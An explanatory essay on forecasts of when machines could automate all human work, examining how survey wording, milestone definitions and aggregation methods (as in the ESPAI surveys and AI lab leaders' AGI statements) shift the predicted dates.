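# Forecasting the full automation of work: how estimates depend on their assumptions

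## What a forecast of full automation contains

A forecast of full automation is an estimate of when machines will be able to do all the work that people now do for pay, or of when they will actually be doing it. AI researchers, economists and specialist forecasters make these forecasts, and the readers include governments that must decide now about schooling, safety rules or power supply for decades ahead. The published dates differ widely. The four below come from work done between October 2023 and May 2026, and each is a median, the year by which the forecasters put the chance of full automation at 50%.

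- Mid-2028: Daniel Kokotajlo's date, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.
- 2047: the date that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), obtained from AI researchers for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
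- 2050: the median expert's date, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, supposing that this happens before 2100.
- 2116: the date from the same survey of AI researchers for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

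Writing software is a small part of human work, which explains some of the 88-year gap between 2028 and 2116. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is harder to explain. Both dates come from one survey, and occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be close to beating them in every occupation. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and do not know its cause. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain it, because all four dates concern what machines could do and exclude the time needed to put them to work.

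### Reading a forecast

A complete forecast attaches a probability to every year. Suppose that a forecaster in 2026 writes down the following (invented) chances that machines will be able to do all human work:

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2050 | 65% |
| 2075 | 80% |
| 2100 | 90% |

This is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The figures never fall, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. They need not reach 100%, and here they leave a 10% chance that the event happens after 2100 or never.

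The median year is 2040. Subtracting each row from the next gives the probability for the years between them, and the most likely five-year period is 2031 to 2035, with 25 percentage points. Yet the same forecaster thinks it 65% likely that the event will not have happened by the end of 2035. Someone could correctly report this table as "early 2030s" or as "2040", but neither summary would show that the middle 80% of the forecast runs from 2030 to 2100.

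Real forecasts have much the same lopsided shape. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the forecast. Ord adds that forecasts with very different medians often overlap a good deal, so people who disagree about "short" and "long" timelines can partly be quoting different parts of similar curves.

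Forecasts that give a single year can also be confused with one another, because the year can stand for different things. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes three: the modal year, which is the single most likely one; the median; and the date a model produces when every input is set to its median. This last date can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Several newspapers had compared an old modal year with a new model's output at median inputs and reported the difference as a postponement. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later, from 2028 in early 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers were not comparing medians.

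A forecast may also depend on a condition. The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without the condition, the panel's chance of arrival by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%. In the invented table, leaving out the cases beyond 2100 would move the median from 2040 to about 2038.

### From capability to economic effect

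A forecast about AI and work may stop at any of four stages. The first is capability, which means that an AI system can do a particular task, such as drafting a contract, to a measured standard. The second is feasibility for all work, a much broader claim. It means that people could build machines that do every kind of work, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. The third is adoption, which means that employers and households do use them. The fourth is the effect on jobs, wages and output.

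The distinction between feasibility and adoption matters most for reading the literature. When Grace and colleagues asked about single tasks, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to, and they told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would decide to. For the questions about all tasks and all occupations, their instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption." Even specialists overlook this distinction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The wording that respondents saw requires no deployment, so the 2116 date should not be read as including delays in adoption.

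Those delays are partly institutional, arising from law, liability, organisations, politics and custom, and partly physical, because robots, chips, power supply and factories take time to build. A machine surgeon that outperformed every human surgeon would still need a regulator's approval and an insurer willing to cover it, and manufacturers would have to build enough of them for the world's hospitals. Adoption alone does not determine what happens to employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard economic models make no definite prediction about the short-run effect of rapid technical change on employment and predict no long-run effect, partly because automating some tasks raises the value of others.

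It follows that people can agree on one link and be decades apart on the next. Sarma and colleagues give the case of a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right. Or take two forecasters who agree that full automation will become feasible in 2040. If one allows five years for adoption and the other forty, their dates for its actual arrival are 2045 and 2080. Agreement on a headline can mislead as well: 2035 plus forty years and 2070 plus five both make 2075, though the two forecasters expect very different machines in the meantime. (The sums are rough. With lopsided distributions, the median of a total is not exactly the total of the medians.)

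Karger and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind when they surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public. They described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030, told respondents that the descriptions did not cover adoption, and asked what the American economy would look like in each case. In the "rapid" case, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even in this case, the economists forecast that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% today.

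Experts' disagreement about long-run growth, employment and inequality came more from their different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy than from their different views of how fast AI would advance. This result doesn't show that experts roughly agree on when full automation will become feasible, and the four medians above suggest that they don't.

### Where the dates come from

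Surveys combine the judgements of many people. A large survey shows the spread of opinion as well as its middle, and a repeated one shows how opinion is changing. However, nobody has exactly the right expertise. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that these researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors involved. For example, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but AI could arguably do so in 2023. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting, but a group questioned in 2022 knew less about AI, and events have already falsified some of their predictions about growth in the computing power used for training. Superforecasters' records also come from near-term political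 and economic questions, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus work like ongoing surveys, since participants can revise their answers as news arrives. But a platform has to settle each question by criteria that someone can check, which narrows what the question covers. The criteria for the Metaculus question on general AI include robotic skills but, as 80,000 Hours notes, not the ability to carry out long projects independently.

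Formal models calculate a date from stated quantities. In the simplest sort, some measure of AI performance doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level that the milestone needs:

years to go = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

If the measure must grow a thousandfold and doubles every year, it will reach the required level in about ten years. It would take about five years if it doubled every six months, and about twenty if it doubled every year but had to grow a millionfold. Real models have many more inputs, but a critic can still find the disputed assumption, change it and see how far the date moves. But the models omit any factor their makers did not think of, and the inputs they do include can be very uncertain. For example, some models take the computing capacity of the human brain as their required level. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of this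 capacity vary by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while modest changes in such assumptions can shift the date by decades.

Individual judgement can make some allowance for the omissions. In April 2025 two versions of a model by Eli Lifland and co-workers gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman AI programmer. Lifland personally said 2030, because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and judged in a 2026 AI Futures Project update that 2030 now looked more accurate. But outsiders cannot examine a personal judgement as they can a model, and such judgements can change a lot. By the group's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020. 80,000 Hours also observes that the heads of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems but have a motive to talk it up.

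The three kinds of forecast influence one another. Survey respondents may have read the models, and modellers choose many of their inputs by judgement. The AI Futures Project extrapolated from three measures of AI progress, got similar dates for automated coding, and found the agreement somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters each time, and they concede that a wish to confirm their existing views may have unconsciously influenced them. Forecasts may agree because they share inputs or judgements, so it is worth checking how much they share before treating their agreement as evidence.

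### What a forecast must state

Experienced forecasters can leave a crucial assumption vague. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2026 that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, while some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite. It now states its dates on the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader needs at least the following before comparing one date with another:

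- The milestone: which work machines must do, at what cost, and whether the date is for feasibility or adoption.
- The form of the question: whether it concerns tasks or occupations, whether respondents supply a year or a probability, and what they must take for granted.
- The rate of progress: how fast AI capability grows, and how much more of it the milestone needs.
- Research feedback: how far AI systems that do AI research speed up further progress.
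- Friction: how many years institutional friction and physical delay add between feasibility and use, including whether the forecaster has set them to zero.

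## Defining full automation

Changing the milestone can move a forecast by decades, even when the same kind of people make it. The best-documented case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran among published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The medians of 2047 and 2116 both come from the 2023 round.

### Every task or every occupation

The organisers ask the question in two forms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people who work for pay, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. In both forms, the organisers tell respondents to ignore anything that gives a human an intrinsic advantage, such as eligibility for jury service, and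 add, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, put the chance at 10% and at 50%.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported waits of 9 and 20 years from 2016 for a 10% chance, which give 2025 and 2036. The 50% years come from the later article by Grace and colleagues, which discusses only the 50% year for FAOL in 2022.

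If occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it 75 years later in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. In the 2023 survey, they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24 years, compared with 14 and 93 years for FAOL. The wait for FAOL is between three and four times as long at both probabilities. A few sceptics who think that some job will not be automated for centuries could not have produced this pattern, because they would hardly have moved the 10% estimate.

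### Possible causes of the gap

The two sets of questions differed in their assumptions as well as their definitions. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so anyone who feared a major war or a collapse of research funding had reason to give a later date for FAOL.

Respondents put the chance of FAOL by 2037 at 10%. They put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives roughly 30% for 2037. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, respondents would have to see about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption before 2037, and also think that it would rule out automation by then. That would be a very pessimistic view of the next 14 years, so the assumption may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

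The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before they reached FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just dated the hardest job they can think of is unlikely to give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI respondents did not answer these questions first, and there are signs that they did not search for the hardest task. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The HLMI forecast, which covers every task, was 24 years. One task cannot take longer than all tasks, so the HLMI date looks somewhat too early by the respondents' own standards. But this inconsistency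 is only 3 years, a small part of the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

Respondents may also have counted different things as work. Based on their experience testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical manipulation when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task. Some respondents may also have thought FAOL required adoption, despite the wording, as Sarma and colleagues did in their review.

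The evidence for the physical explanation is weak. When respondents named occupations likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). Apart from healthcare, little of this is manual work. Respondents also expected a machine to wire a new house sooner (in 17 years) than AI would prove publishable theorems (in 22 years).

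The 2016 answers point in the same direction. Grace and colleagues broke down the forecasts by the region where respondents had taken their first degree. The median wait until machines could do the job of an AI researcher was 80 years among those educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, against 45 years for every task in the sample as a whole. AI research involves little physical work, so a single desk job was enough to take the date far beyond HLMI. (The group educated in Asia even put AI researchers later than all occupations, at 109 years against 104.)

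This suggests that the word "occupation" itself matters. A respondent who pictures a whole job may include things that no list of tasks mentions, such as noticing what needs doing or answering for the result. Task benchmarks give this idea some support. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. However, slow adoption could also explain the muted effects, even if the test left out nothing important about the jobs.

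The published answers can't show how much each of these causes contributed to the 69-year gap, because the assumption about science, the preceding questions and the word "occupation" all changed together. An experiment that changed one at a time could separate their effects. Until then, pooling the answers to both questions is better than quoting 2047 or 2116 alone, which presents half of a contradictory result as the experts' view. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools them and gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range averages the conflicting answers but does not resolve the contradiction.

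### The last few percent

"Every task" is an extreme standard, because a single stubborn exception postpones the date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, measured the price of such a standard by asking about smaller shares as well. In the summer of 2018 they questioned people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. Their subject was "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people were then paid to do, and AI had only to match a typical human. They distinguished between many specialised systems that cover the tasks together and one broadly capable system that covers them alone. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching each level after the following number of years:

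| Share of tasks | Specialised systems together | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

With specialised systems, the step from 50% to 90% of tasks takes 15 years, and the step from 90% to 99% takes 25. Each percentage point takes about four and a half months in the first step and nearly three years in the second. The figures for 99% are also somewhat too early, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had to leave out fifteen respondents' answers that amounted to "never" for that level. FAOL also includes the final 1%, and no one knows how long that would take.

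These dates are much closer to those for HLMI than to those for FAOL, as one would expect if the word "task" leads people to give earlier dates. The comparison is loose, though, because matching a typical person is easier than beating all workers on both quality and cost.

A lower standard can produce earlier forecasts. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040, 21 years earlier than the 2016 figure for HLMI. The wording explains only part of the difference, because over 40% of the responses came from groups with a special interest in general AI, and these groups gave the earliest dates.

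Sarma and colleagues still define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as systems that can do "most" economically valuable work at or above human level. Taken literally, "most" means anything above half. The 2018 answers put the automation of half of all tasks 40 years before the automation of 99% of them.

### Milestones in current use

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have generally preferred narrower milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has its own definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has two relevant milestones: the Automated Coder (AC), the software milestone that Kokotajlo dated to 2028, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses "transformative AI" to mean something close to full economic automation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal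 AGI", as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

| Milestone | Share of tasks | Physical work | Human comparator | Cost limit | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | Up to 5 times the cost of human labour | Feasibility, but the system must be on sale |
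| AC | All coding at a leading AI company | No | The company's own coders, working without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | Feasibility |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in the model, 95% of US remote jobs | No | Top human experts | Half of US AI computing power for any 10% of those jobs | Feasibility |
| Full economic automation | Every economically valuable task | Yes | Humans, level unstated | None stated | Feasibility; full automation follows "if implemented" |
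| Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | No | Typical person | None stated | Feasibility |

Only full economic automation covers plumbing, nursing and construction. A forecast that uses any of the other four definitions applies to only part of the labour market, even if the definition's name sounds general.

The definitions also set different limits on cost. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP's AGI may cost up to five times as much. Employers would rarely pay that, so LEAP's milestone could arrive years before machines became cheaper than people, even in office work. TED-AI need not be plentiful either. If half of the country's AI computing power is enough for only a tenth of remote jobs, all of it would cover about a fifth, and the rest could not be automated until more chips were made.

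"Full" can also describe different degrees of independence from people. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three thresholds by what would happen to output if either the people or the machines stopped working. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce something, however little, with no people present. Tractors and harvesters multiply a farmer's output, but farming has not reached adequacy because they would stand idle without farmers. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as already happens in chess.

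AC is a case of parity, because the test is whether a company would rather lose its human coders or its AI. People may still be better than AI at many parts of the work at that point. HLMI is close to supremacy. For AI research, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. A three-year gap matters little in a forecast for 2116, but Cotra points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

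Even careful forecasters summarize their own definitions loosely. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which differs from the test in the table. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, although the model's criterion is 95% of remote jobs. Sources also define the same term differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, "transformative AI" must be able to do every valuable task, but in the 2018 survey it needs to do only half or more of economically useful work. A forecast's date depends on the full criteria, so readers need to check them before using it.

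Definitions don't explain every disagreement. TED-AI must match top experts, so in that respect it is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI. Yet in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows progress, while LEAP's median date for AGI was 2050. This suggests that the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### What heads of AI laboratories mean by AGI

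Statements by the heads of AI companies get more attention than any survey, and most of them are about AGI. Comparing these statements can be misleading. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. A month later the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. The two appear to disagree by several years.

Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts refer to different systems. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, reproduces Hassabis's definition of a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and physical intelligence. The cognitive part matches what Legg calls "full AGI", and The Decoder reports that Legg expects this three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, within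 Hassabis's range.

Hassabis has since changed his date. According to Marcus, within months of the January remarks he was saying 2030, give or take a year. Later in 2026 he said two to three years, which *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives as 2028 to 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives his newer definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, with no mention of the body. If the definition no longer includes robots, the date has changed partly because he is forecasting something different. The intellectual standard does not seem to have fallen, though, since Hassabis still wants to test AGI by its ability to make a discovery like Einstein's. Tom's Guide adds that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and economists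 take the subject seriously.

Legg's definition has been more stable. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, and said it would have arrived once a determined search found no such task at which it fell short. Legg's forecast also changed little until November 2026, when Digg reported a provisional 65% chance of arrival before 2028. Legg has always forecast AGI's arrival rather than its adoption. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that Legg told a conference that year that AGI might come soon but that its practical deployment was "decades away", because AI had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature.

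Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* notes that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently said AGI was already here, a claim that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called premature. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was worded too imprecisely to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a testable version, which Anthropic might not accept, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

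### Questions to put to a definition

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that most white-collar tasks would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Unlike many predictions, this one has a deadline, but it leaves much unspecified.

- What share, and of what? "Most" could mean 51% or 95%. It could refer to kinds of task, hours worked or wages paid, and a few kinds of task may take up most of the hours. Some percentages have nothing to do with work. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, but on ten areas of cognition and against a well-educated adult.
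- Does it include physical work? "White-collar" suggests not. But an architect visits building sites and a hospital manager walks the wards, and it is unclear whether such tasks count.
- Better than whom? Suleyman named no comparator. A system that drafts contracts as well as an average trainee is a much smaller achievement than one that drafts them as well as a firm's best partner.
- At what cost, and with how much human help? "Fully" suggests that nobody checks the output. If a lawyer still reads every draft, the drafting may count as automated while the contract does not.
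- Feasible or in use? "Will be automated" sounds like adoption, which would require firms around the world to reorganise their offices in 18 months. As a claim about what AI could do in a well-run trial, the sentence is far more modest.
- Who decides whether it has happened? LEAP counts its AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it exists. Suleyman's prediction came with no judge and no test.

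When SmarterX asked its audience about the prediction, half of the 80 respondents chose "partially realistic; some tasks will be, but not most", and another 35% called it too aggressive. SmarterX concluded that people accepted the direction and objected to the timeline. But respondents who chose the most popular answer disagreed with the share of tasks, and they might have accepted the deadline for a smaller share.

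## Asking experts and combining their answers

Surveys that share a definition can still produce dates decades apart, because the date also depends on who answers, whether the organisers ask for a year or a probability, and how they combine the answers. ESPAI is well suited to measuring these effects because its organisers randomly assigned respondents different question wordings and released the anonymised answers for others to analyse.

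### How the ESPAI survey works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found working e-mail addresses for 18,459. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have little reason to opt in or out. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that this reward brought in more replies. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part.

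That rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the other 85% might have given different dates. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who had replied as among those who had not, and women were 66% as common. Most such characteristics had no clear connection with the HLMI date, but region did. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and respondents who had taken their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, infers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

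The organisers assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question and about 770 answered the FAOL question. Each person gave three points on a probability curve, each a number of years paired with a probability, such as "20 years, 30%".

The organisers then cleaned the data. They discarded sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible for an event that can only happen once. They corrected entries where someone had typed "2033" instead of "10 years". They kept answers of "never" but entered them as 100 million years.

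AI Impacts has since published a fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the 50% year moved from 2047 to 2042 for HLMI and from 2116 to 2098 for FAOL. The gap between the two narrowed from 69 years to 56, but FAOL was still about four times as far away as HLMI in 2024 (74 years against 18), as it had been in 2023.

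The new round also has weaknesses. Only 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds people to invite. The answers were already 21 months old when the results appeared in September 2026.

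### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers randomly assigned half the respondents to each of two question forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents saw a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and estimated the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. In the fixed-years form, they saw a number of years and estimated the probability of the milestone within that time. The periods for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. For most other milestones, the last period was 50 years; the organisers used 40 for HLMI by mistake in an early round and kept it for consistency.

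The two forms ask about the same curve, so they should produce the same points. The median answers to the 2023 HLMI question, which Tom Adamczewski tabulated for AI Impacts, show that they do not:

| Fixed probabilities: years until HLMI is this likely | Fixed years: chance of HLMI within this time |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

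The time until a 10% chance doubles from 5 years in one column to 10 in the other, and the time until a 50% chance doubles from 20 years to 40. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after fitting curves to the answers. The 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) for people who supplied probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

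The organisers assigned the wordings at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't plausibly account for the 17-year gap. The effect of the wording is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which attracted much more attention. That change was real in that both surveys used both wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 figures was earlier than the combined 2022 figure. But if one survey had asked only for years and the next only for probabilities, the organisers could have reported a large shift in expert opinion when nobody had changed their mind.

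The effect extends beyond HLMI. When asked about the automation of retail sales, the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those who instead supplied the year for a 50% chance gave one earlier than 2043. Few respondents may have had a settled view. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and people who work out an answer on the spot are likely to take cues from the numbers they are shown.

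ESPAI also asks about progress without asking for a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that went from nothing to a third of the way in 10 years would need another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far from the 93 years for FAOL, although it concerns single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration.

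### From three points to one curve

The organisers can't just average the years that respondents give. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities form was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000. If "never" counts as 100 million years, fewer than 1% of respondents need to give that answer to produce such a mean. Grace and colleagues average probabilities instead, in three steps.

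1. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of smooth curves that start at 0% on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%, and two numbers fix the shape of each curve. If the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the organisers choose the curve F that makes the sum of the squared errors, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², as small as possible.
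2. For every future year, they take the mean of the probabilities on all the individual curves. These means form the group's cumulative distribution.
3. They find the year in which the group's curve reaches 50%.

The first step distorts some answers because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. In one case that Adamczewski examined, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Under the squared-error rule, this miss counts no more than one between 50% and 60%. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data and replaced them with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The group's curve hardly changed, so the distortions matter little for the headline dates.

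The second step matters more. Suppose that three forecasters give these (invented) chances that full automation will have become feasible:

| By | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 2060 | 90% | 35% | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| 2080 | 95% | 50% | 35% | 60% | 50% |
| 2100 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

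The mean reaches 50% in 2060 and the median in 2080. Averaging the three people's own 50% years (2030, 2080 and 2100) gives a third correctly calculated answer, 2070.

The mean reaches 50% earlier than the median because Ana's high probabilities raise it in the early years, while the median doesn't depend on how far Ana's answers are from Ben's. By 2100 the mean is lower than the median, at 75% compared with 80%, because Chloe's probability is low. If Chloe changed all her answers to 0%, the mean would not reach 50% until about 2083, but the median would still reach it in 2080.

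The choice therefore depends on how much one trusts the extreme answers. The median limits the effect of an extreme answer like Ana's, which helps if Ana is overconfident but wastes information if Ana knows something the others don't.

Statisticians have proposed other methods, including one that averages odds instead of probabilities and so gives more weight to extreme answers. If two forecasters say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only slightly, to 5.05%, but the odds method gives 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use the odds method on ESPAI because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the group's result to 0% or 100%.

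### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In the 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski used the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight. Adamczewski also recalculated the dates by the original method and got a 50% year for FAOL slightly different from the published 2116.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
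| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean does not reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance for centuries, which pulls the average down. That year is therefore a poor basis for planning. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents put the chance at 80% or more, however low the others' estimates are. This makes the pooled forecast look more confident than either of the forecasts above it, although the experts disagree just as much.

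Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling the questions is an improvement and has very low confidence that using the median is. Part of the argument for pooling is that a single figure would stop writers from choosing the date they prefer. Of seven academic works that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six reported only HLMI and one reported both. However, neither question produced the pooled date of 2073.

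Adamczewski's other recommendations are easier to accept. They include quoting the 20% and 80% years instead of a single date, and showing how widely the experts differ. For 2048, the middle half of the individual curves range from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Readers can easily miss this disagreement in ESPAI's graphs, which show a narrow band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, so it shrinks as more people reply, even if they still disagree.

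For 2103, the middle half of the experts' probabilities run from 25% to 100%. In a comment on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), one reader pointed out that at least a quarter of the experts were apparently certain of full automation by then, and doubted that they were really experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. Some respondents do give probabilities of exactly 100%, but the criticism is partly unfair, since no one was asked about 2103. Someone who gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 leaves a 10% chance of a later date, but the curve that the analyst draws through that person's three points may reach nearly 100% by 2103.

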